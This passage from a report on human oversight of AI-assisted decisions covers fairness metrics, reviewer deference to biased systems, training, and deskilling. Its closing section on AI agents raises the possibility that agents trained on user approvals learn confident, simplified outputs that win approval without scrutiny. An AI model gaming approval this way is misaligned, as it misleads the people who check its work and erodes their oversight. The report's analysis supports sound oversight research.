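One official is unlikely to see that many. Suppose foreign nationals make 2,000 of the invented office's 10,000 claims and 168 of the 670 that are flagged. If ten officials share the flagged claims equally, each reviews about 17 from foreign nationals and 50 from British citizens. Even an official who kept a perfect tally would have only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 30%.

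### A risk score without reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the officials who reviewed the system's outputs couldn't see that it used nationality. From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score applications for their risk of being inaccurate. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and according to Amnesty International, people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case manually. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the civil servant received no information about why the score was high.

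A list of the model's inputs would have shown the civil servant, from the first case, that it used nationality. Without one, the civil servant could only look for something wrong with an application the model had marked as suspicious. Under the strict rules of the time, a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution could lead to a demand to repay large sums at once. Checks this strict will find a fault in many honest applications, so any group the model selects more often will seem to make more mistakes. The model also adapted to experience, and Amnesty International describes the result as a discriminatory loop.

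Showing officials the inputs might not have prevented discrimination. *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, published by the European digital rights network EDRi, says that the tax authorities also searched manually for all applicants of a certain nationality after suspecting some people with links to that nationality of fraud. The authorities had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation, which gave them a reason to seize money whether or not the accusations were correct. An official there who saw nationality among the reasons for a score might have considered it useful.

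Parents couldn't point out the problem either, because the authorities consistently refused to explain their decisions. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

### Equal error rates or equal predictive value

An office that counts its decisions by group still has to choose what to compare. Suppose 1.5% of British citizens' claims are incorrect, compared with 4% of foreign nationals' claims, perhaps because people with earnings in two countries have more to report. In both groups, the system flags 90% of incorrect claims and 5% of correct ones.

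| | British citizens | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 120 | 80 |
| Incorrect claims flagged | 108 | 72 |
| Correct claims flagged | 394 | 96 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 43% |

The system's error rates are the same for both groups, but its predictive value is twice as high for foreign nationals. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who later worked on the Allegheny County child-welfare study, published an identity that explains why:

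FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the predictive value, and FNR is the share of incorrect claims that the system misses. Among N claims, the system raises N × p × (1 − FNR) right flags and N × (1 − p) × FPR wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to right flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives the formula.

If two groups have different base rates of incorrect claims, and a system has the same predictive value and misses the same share of incorrect claims in both, its false positive rates must differ unless it raises no false alarms or catches nothing. The developer could adjust the benefits system so that 27% of flags are right in both groups while it still catches 90% of incorrect claims. It would then wrongly flag 294 British citizens, or 3.7% of those with correct claims, and 196 foreign nationals, or 10.2%.

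This conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true, because the recorded reoffending rate was higher among the black defendants.

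Unequal referral rates count as bias under some definitions of fairness but not others, so people can also disagree about whether DWP's model for Universal Credit advances is biased. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but by DWP's measure its referrals were about equally reliable for both groups. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's account of internal DWP documents, describes the model as showing consistent, statistically significant bias.

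An official who treats everyone alike doesn't remove such a disparity. Suppose the benefits system has equal predictive value for both groups, and the official overturns 77% of the wrong flags in each (a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0). About 67 British citizens and 44 foreign nationals with correct claims still lose their payments, and foreign nationals with correct claims are still nearly three times as likely as their British counterparts to do so. To close the gap, the official would have to accept weaker evidence for overturning flags on foreign nationals, and would then mistakenly clear about 33 of their 72 flagged incorrect claims instead of 16.

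An official can also create a disparity the system didn't have. If the system's error rates are equal for both groups, as in the table, an official who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand more evidence before overturning a flag on a foreign national, because that flag is more likely to be right. The best criterion is −0.19 for foreign nationals and −0.86 for British citizens. An official who used these criteria would refuse correct claims from foreign nationals about three times as often as correct claims from British citizens. This is statistical discrimination by nationality, and foreign nationals whose correct claims are refused because of it suffer injustice by generalisation.

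An instruction to "be fair to foreign nationals" therefore gives the official little guidance. The office has to say which measure of fairness applies, whether to use one standard of evidence for everybody, and whether the official may take a group's predictive value into account. If the office wants equal false positive rates, it has to change the system, because an official who applies one standard to every file can't produce them.

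### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Unlike the Dutch civil servants, these reviewers could see what the AI was doing.

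The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

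Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well. 460 professionals worked alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Its display also graded every characteristic, for example with two minus signs for being a woman or one for being Italian, which is about as clear as evidence of discrimination in a single case can be.

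The professionals nevertheless followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, and chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the overall grades were two steps apart. In a longer report on the same experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) found that users rated the two AIs as equally fair. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations.

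Bankers would have earned more by following the AI's recommendations. Those with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid an average of 110 units, but the applicants it recommended repaid 120. With the fair AI, the figures were 107 and 115. Professionals without AI did no better than random choice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that they had seen algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

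But the generic AI still changed whom professionals chose. Professionals without AI favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The evidence on nationality is firmer because, in the longer report, the AI's grades for nationality clearly influenced choices, while its grades for gender did so only marginally. The swing against women in that report was most pronounced among male professionals.

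An AI that people mostly ignore can still affect who is chosen if it always pushes in the same direction. If professionals choose the better-graded applicant 55% of the time instead of 50%, better-graded applicants gain 50 extra places in every 1,000 choices. Reliably telling 55% from an even split takes about 780 choices. Each professional made 12, so none of them could have noticed the difference from their own choices.

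The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with an AI as without one. German professionals who used the fair AI still favoured Germans, although it ignored nationality. A right to override a fair system can therefore introduce discrimination, much as selective adherence does.

The experiment gave the professionals little chance to do better. They had six facts about each applicant and no CV or conversation, so they knew nothing relevant that the generic AI didn't. Adding up numbers for five minutes is also very different from a real job. The results support the claim that reviewers don't automatically correct for a bias they know about more strongly than they support any estimate of how often a recruiter would discriminate at work.

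### Why some reviewers deferred far more

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger deference among 528 American adults recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. All five candidates were men, and four were qualified. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The candidates' names and club memberships indicated their race. The researchers had tested the work histories beforehand to make sure the four qualified candidates were about equally good.

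Participants did the task once without AI and then three times with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, one moderately favoured one race, and one completely favoured one race. The moderate bias matched the bias the researchers had found when three real language models screened résumés.

For high-status jobs, participants chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time without AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI moderately favoured White candidates, recommending them 74% of the time, participants chose more White than non-White candidates 75% of the time.

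The 90% may be slightly too high, because the study excluded the 15% of trials in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. The AI never recommended that candidate, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people who followed it least. But they can't account for most of the shift from 49% to 90%.

A participant who saw the AI recommend both White candidates had little reason to suspect bias, because an AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would do the same in one case out of six. In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious. An exploratory analysis supports this. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when the AI fully followed racial stereotypes, recommending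 only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status jobs. When it did the reverse, their choices moved by 49 percentage points on average.

But the European professionals followed an openly discriminatory AI just as much as a fair one, so obviousness doesn't explain why they deferred so much less. A third experiment helps show what else might matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved a mark of 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

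When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.58 points from the correct mark if they thought the proposal came from an AI, and 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague. The AI label widened the gap by an estimated 22% after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

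| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Goulas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,411 human resources and banking professionals | 528 members of the public | 1,339 teachers |
| Decision | One of two applicants, 12 times | Three of five candidates, four times | One mark |
| Evidence in the file | Six facts on which applicants differed | Equally good résumés | A list of right and wrong answers |
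| What reviewers knew about the AI | Whether it used gender and nationality | Nothing about its bias | That it had produced the mark |
| Main result | Chose the better-graded applicant about 55% of the time at the widest gap | Favoured the same race as the AI up to 90% of the time | Corrected harsh marks less if they came from an AI |

The results most likely differ because reviewers had more reason to disagree with the algorithm in some studies than in others. The résumé study's candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose between them. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education and income, and they had just written down which characteristics they preferred. The teachers had a list that contradicted the proposed mark, and on average they corrected about half of its three-point error.

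The experiments also differed in other ways. Wilson and colleagues set a time limit and told participants that the study was about whether AI saves time and agrees with people. They paid a fixed fee, while the professionals earned more for good choices. The percentages also measure different things, since anyone who picked both White candidates in the résumé study had a White majority. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each one matters.

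Recruiters often face choices like those in the résumé study, with more good applicants than interview slots and little to separate the last few. An AI's bias would influence those close choices most, and none of them would look like a mistake. The benefits official is usually closer to the teachers' position, because a payslip can show that a flag is wrong.

The grading experiment did not vary the students' gender or background, so it isn't direct evidence about discrimination. But discriminatory systems typically harm people by judging them too harshly, and teachers corrected overly harsh grades less when they believed an AI had given them. The difference was small, at about 0.3 points out of 10, and its cause is unclear. Goulas and colleagues think teachers saw a harsh AI as competent and responsible, but on average the teachers rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague.

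### Monitoring outputs and overrides

Comparing flags and overrides across groups can reveal discrimination that no official could see, and can show where it comes from. If the system wrongly flags foreign nationals more often, the developer has to change it. If the system treats both groups alike but officials overturn fewer of its wrong flags on foreign nationals, the office has to change how officials review them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring AI-assisted decisions for emerging biases and letting reviewers record their reasons for an override.

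The override rate for each group is the easiest figure to collect, but it can be misleading. Suppose the system has the equal error rates in the earlier table, and the official reviews flags on British citizens with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0. The official then either reviews flags on foreign nationals the same way or demands more evidence from them.

| | British citizens | Foreign nationals, same standard | Foreign nationals, stricter standard |
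|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned | 305 of 394 | 74 of 96 | 58 of 96 |
| Right flags overturned | 25 of 108 | 16 of 72 | 8 of 72 |
| All flags overturned | 66% | 54% | 39% |

An official who applies the same standard to both groups still overturns a smaller share of flags on foreign nationals (54%) than on British citizens (66%), because more of the flags on foreign nationals are right. An analyst who saw only those two figures might wrongly accuse the official of discrimination. If the official were stricter with foreign nationals, the analyst would see 66% for British citizens and 39% for foreign nationals, and couldn't tell how much of that gap was justified. The first row shows the unequal treatment, because the stricter official overturns 77% of the wrong flags on British citizens but only 60% of those on foreign nationals.

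To fill in that row, the office must independently determine which flags were wrong. Detecting a difference between 77% and 60% takes about 115 wrong flags in each group, but 10,000 claims produce only 96 for foreign nationals. The larger number of British claims would partly make up for this, but the office would still need to investigate nearly all 670 flags fully. For smaller groups, such as foreign seasonal workers, the margins of error would usually be too wide to draw any conclusion.

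The office also needs to know who belongs to which group, but it may have good reasons not to record ethnicity. Big Brother Watch notes that nationality and reported illness can serve as proxies for ethnicity and disability. These proxies are imprecise. For example, an analyst who uses nationality in place of ethnicity will count British citizens from ethnic minorities with the majority, and may miss discrimination against them.

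Making these comparisons takes more statistical skill than reviewing a file. An analyst who tests 20 unrelated differences at the 5% level has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result by luck, even if none of the differences is real. The analyst also has to decide which claims to compare. If foreign nationals are more often self-employed, and self-employed people's claims are harder to check, it makes sense to compare self-employed people with each other. But adjusting for postcode might hide discrimination if the system uses postcodes as a proxy for nationality.

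EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. This could work for a team, but each of the ten officials in the invented office would review only about ten wrong flags on foreign nationals. Overturning six of them instead of eight could easily be chance, and an official could reasonably object to being given that figure as evidence of prejudice.

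An office can get clearer results by using the method of the résumé study. It could take past claims it knows were wrongly flagged, make two versions of each that differ only in the claimant's name and nationality, and give each version to a different official. About 115 pairs would be enough to detect the difference between 77% and 60%, without waiting for more foreign nationals to claim. The office could also run both versions through the system to see whether the flag changes. This would reveal direct use of nationality but not the use of a proxy such as postcode, which would be the same in both versions.

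*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess whether human control works, because human control may otherwise make matters worse for the people affected. Whoever makes these assessments also needs the authority to change the system or the officials' instructions. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. If an office told reviewers like these about a disparity but left their instructions unchanged, they would probably carry on as before.

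## Training, working conditions and the loss of skill

If officials accept too many incorrect flags from an algorithm, their office will probably train them. It could also change what the screen shows, allow more time for each file or make flags easier to overturn. Some of these measures work considerably better than others, and some of the most popular have the weakest evidence. Reviewers' abilities can also change as they use a system, so training that works at launch may not be enough two years later.

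### General AI literacy

General courses teach what AI systems can do, how to instruct them and why their outputs need checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial conducted in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

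Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points.

These doctors were evidently still susceptible to bad advice after twenty hours of training. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested a lesson in AI literacy, using a task in which people ranked items for a survival scenario with an assistant's help. The lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. People whose own initial ranking was good did better.

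The assistant's advice was also worse when it repeated more of the user's mistakes. These errors are hard to catch because the assistant appears to be an independent source that agrees with the user. For example, if a benefits official tells a chatbot why a claim looks suspicious, the chatbot may repeat the same suspicion in better prose.

Teaching people about bias also doesn't fill gaps in their knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that these gaps contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. For example, an official who doesn't know how holiday pay counts as income won't catch a mistake about it by being more sceptical.

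### Lessons on one system, and practice with feedback

More specific warnings may work better if they are strong enough. In experiments that Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson published in 2023, people searched mammograms with software that marks possible cancers. Telling them about the software's drawbacks made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced their over-reliance on it.

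Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, compared knowing about a system's weakness with experiencing it. Their revised paper, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), describes the experiment in detail. They asked 1,263 people to estimate the number of dots in each of 16 images. Each image contained between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the minute allowed. Participants guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again, and they earned more for accurate guesses.

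The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges and scaled up the count. Because the dots were denser in the centre, its estimates were much too low. Some participants saw the patches and read how the algorithm used them, which gave them enough information to work out the problem without being told. Some learned the true number after each round.

| What participants received | How closely they followed the algorithm | Accuracy of their final guesses | Rounds in which the algorithm beat them on average |
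|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | Most closely | Baseline | 14 of 16 |
| Explanation | Less closely | No better, possibly worse | 13 of 16 |
| True answers | Slightly less closely | Better | 2 of 16 |
| Both | Least closely | No significant difference | 4 of 16 |

The explanation led people to depart from the algorithm's estimate but did not bring their answers closer to the truth. Walter concludes in a policy brief, *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. Participants who realised that the estimate was too low could have used it as a minimum, but the researchers saw no evidence that they did. Some instead made absurdly low guesses, which account for much of the explanation's apparent harm.

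Feedback improved accuracy, but perhaps not because people learned about the algorithm. Someone who learns that the last image had 2,000 dots can estimate the next one by comparison and ignore the algorithm. A benefits official can't do this, because knowing the right answer on the last claim helps very little with the next. The official would have to learn from feedback which kinds of flag tend to be wrong. Walter recommends feedback mainly where the algorithm, the task, the data and the reviewer all stay the same.

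Biermann and colleagues also gave both aids to another 302 people and alternated the original images with images whose dots were evenly spread. The algorithm was accurate on the evenly spread images. Participants followed it more closely on those, and its success there did not make them trust it more on the original images. People can therefore learn when to rely on a system, at least if they know how it works and see the results.

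The average participant finished in 14 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learning would last a week or carry over to another algorithm. In the study by Becker and colleagues, students who searched for letters improved mainly on the letter they saw most often in practice, which suggests that such learning is narrow. Until someone tests how far it carries over, an office should expect to repeat its training for each new system and after any update that changes the kinds of error the system makes.

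Useful practice for the benefits official might be to judge 20 past flags, seeing the result of a full investigation after each decision. The set should include several examples of each common failure, such as insurance payouts that look like wages. Errors should not be rare in the set, because immediate feedback made people more likely to miss rare targets in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined.

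### When an explanation helps to check an output

An explanation is most useful if it makes an output easier to verify. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. If a flag comes with the note "£1,900 received on 4 March, not in reported earnings", the official can go straight to that line of the bank statement and ask about it. Cutting the check from 15 minutes to three would let the official check 20 files an hour instead of four. A note such as "unusual income pattern" saves no time, because the official still doesn't know where to look.

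An explanation that would sound just as good beside a wrong output can persuade reviewers, but it doesn't help them spot errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public used AI labels to help them make decisions about tutoring. When the label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong labels, while highlighting had no notable effect. Tutors also lost their advantage over the public when they saw only the written reasoning. A likely reason is that readers get a finished argument from written reasoning, whereas with highlighting they have to look at the evidence again.

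People also use poor shortcuts to judge explanations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed displays changed how often participants followed the AI's advice but did not make them better at telling when it was wrong. The advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of all the advice (20.8 percentage points correct and 9.7 points wrong). They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, which gives a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of only about 0.3. Their final accuracy can't have been higher than 64%, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

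### Confidence figures, sets of answers and deciding first

A calibrated confidence score can direct the official's attention to doubtful outputs. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's reliability on each case but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers thought that people might also need knowledge the model lacked. An official who learns that a flag is uncertain but has no payslip to check it against can only guess.

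A system can also show a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set contains the right one, say, 90% of the time. A long set means that the system is unsure. In a randomised trial that Jesse Cresswell and colleagues published in 2024, people were more accurate with sets that varied in length than with fixed-length sets that contained the right answer equally often.

Such sets suit questions with many possible answers, such as which disease a patient has. For a benefit claim, the system could list only "correct", "incorrect" or both, and "both" would mean that the answer was uncertain. The 90% is an average over all cases. The invented system would already meet it with single answers, which are right for 94.9% of claims, even though 73% of its flags are wrong. To make the sets informative, the office would have to require 90% among the flagged claims.

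Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output did not help in the heart-sound trial, though it might be expected to preserve their independence. Everyone in Biermann and colleagues' experiment also guessed before seeing the algorithm's estimate, and most of those who received no other help still couldn't judge its quality. Deciding first does at least leave a record, which the office can use to see how often a flag changes an official's mind and whether the change is usually for the better.

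Other designs prompt people to think as they decide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people who checked AI-written plans and drafts for errors. People who had to consider the plan's assumptions were the most accurate. Those who got "what if" questions did worse than those with no prompt, and those who got both prompts scored between the assumptions and no-prompt groups. For the benefits official, a prompt might state the assumption behind a flag, such as that a job continued after March, which the official can check with a letter from the employer. Officials' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

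### Time, targets and authority

None of these aids can help a reviewer who doesn't open the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the rejections in batches.

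At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. At that pace, the benefits official would get through all 670 flags in under 14 minutes, compared with 168 hours at 15 minutes per file. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so a doctor may have read a few claims properly, but that would have left even less time for the rest.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool rather than AI and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, though, and a doctor's signature means little on a claim the doctor hasn't read. Policyholders sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

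Even officials with enough time may have reasons to confirm a flag they doubt. If confirming takes one click but overturning requires a ten-minute form, an official with a daily target for closed files loses ten minutes with every correct override. The office could remove this incentive by asking for one sentence of reasons for either decision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping volume targets, rewarding careful review and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when an output is approved.

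Reviewers also need protection when a reasonable override turns out badly. The computer scientist Allan Tucker, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI may have to defend the decision, so agreeing with it can feel safer. If managers investigate only mistaken overrides, officials will learn to override less often, so managers should examine mistaken confirmations just as closely.

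Faas and colleagues warn that reviewing can be monotonous and detached from what drew experts to their field. Participants in their workshops wanted a clear role, some understanding of how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other reviewers.

### The people around the reviewer

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) puts contact with other people at the centre of a theory of oversight. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions at work. If so, a reviewer's ability to oversee a system depends partly on who they work with. Regulators, however, tend to imagine a single professional who uses their expertise to correct one machine's mistakes.

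Reviewers learn from their colleagues, but a risk score that looks certain or a convincing text may make them less likely to ask for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Reviewers who get used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take. Reviewers also need contact with the people they decide about and with developers, who should watch how people work as well as interview experts.

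In the invented office, 34 of the 40 seasonal workers with flags have a correct claim. If ten officials share the flags equally, each sees three or four of these false alarms and may think them unimportant. The officials see all 34 if they compare notes. A developer can then look for the cause, and a claimant can explain that the final wage of the season often arrives a month late.

Banks's argument is theoretical and doesn't establish that offices with better working relationships catch more errors. Colleagues can also spread a mistaken belief about seasonal workers. The office can reduce that risk by having officials record their decisions before discussing a case. It would still have to measure whether the discussions improve later decisions.

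### How people lose a skill

Training and good working conditions may not be enough if using the system makes people worse at the task. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, yet they have to take over in situations it can't handle. Gaube and colleagues add that operators lose feedback. An official who used to assess every claim learned from their mistakes, but one who confirms flags may never find out which of their judgements would have been wrong.

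When people's unaided performance falls, they may still have the ability but have stopped using it because they are waiting for the machine's signal. They may also have moved their effort elsewhere, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call skill reallocation. For example, a doctor whose software points out growths in the bowel might spend less time searching each image and more time exposing the whole surface. Van de Sande and colleagues consider reallocation unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong.

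Newcomers face a different problem, since they may never learn the task. An experienced official can remember how to trace undeclared earnings, which a recruit who has only reviewed flags has never done.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study Van de Sande and colleagues were responding to, provides the best-known evidence of skill loss. It examined four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the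 three months after.

Before the clinics had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days when they worked without it. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

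The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so other changes that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

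The results on days with AI are also hard to explain. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when they had AI, a lower share than they had found without it in the autumn, though the difference was not statistically significant. Workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection on all days, or the doctors may have searched so much less carefully that the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the unaided doctors in those trials had already got worse. Their data can't separate these explanations.

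The five women doctors also account for roughly two thirds of the decline, although they performed only about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. People who start with unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

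### Evidence against lasting skill loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
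|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When researchers measured this | On days without AI, while doctors still used it on others | After AI was gone | After AI was gone |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one.

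Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have been in the habit of waiting for its signals. That habit might fade once the AI is gone. This would reassure an office that plans to retire its system, but would be less reassuring for one whose system crashes, because its officials would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

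Other studies of colonoscopy are also fairly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, although doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who started with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but this was a retrospective study of six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

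These studies suggest that skill may decline temporarily, but they do not prove a lasting decline. They also concern a visual search that doctors do many times a week. A benefits official who stops applying the rules on self-employment might forget them, and the rules might change in the meantime.

### AI agents and the people who supervise them

AI agents carry out many steps on their own, such as searching records, writing code and contacting people. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising them erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to approve the agent's actions while doing their own task, and the agent produces plans and records faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work, so they become less able to recognise a mistake when they do look.

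If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success when improving an agent, a tired user who approves everything gives them false information. Training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. The next user would then find it even harder to notice errors.

An agent that gathers a claimant's payslips, writes to the employer and drafts the decision might ask for approval 12 times per claim. An official with 67 claims would then face 804 requests. If the office recorded each approval as proof that the agent had acted correctly, the developer would mostly learn how to get officials to click "approve".

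Overload and inattention are well documented, and software developers report them when they supervise coding agents. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. It comes partly from self-reports and from an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity does not measure the ability to catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, not an observation. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which maps the risks of workplace agents, classifies 1,420 of its scenarios, or 17%, as a loss of checking and independent judgement. That share does not measure how often such losses occur.

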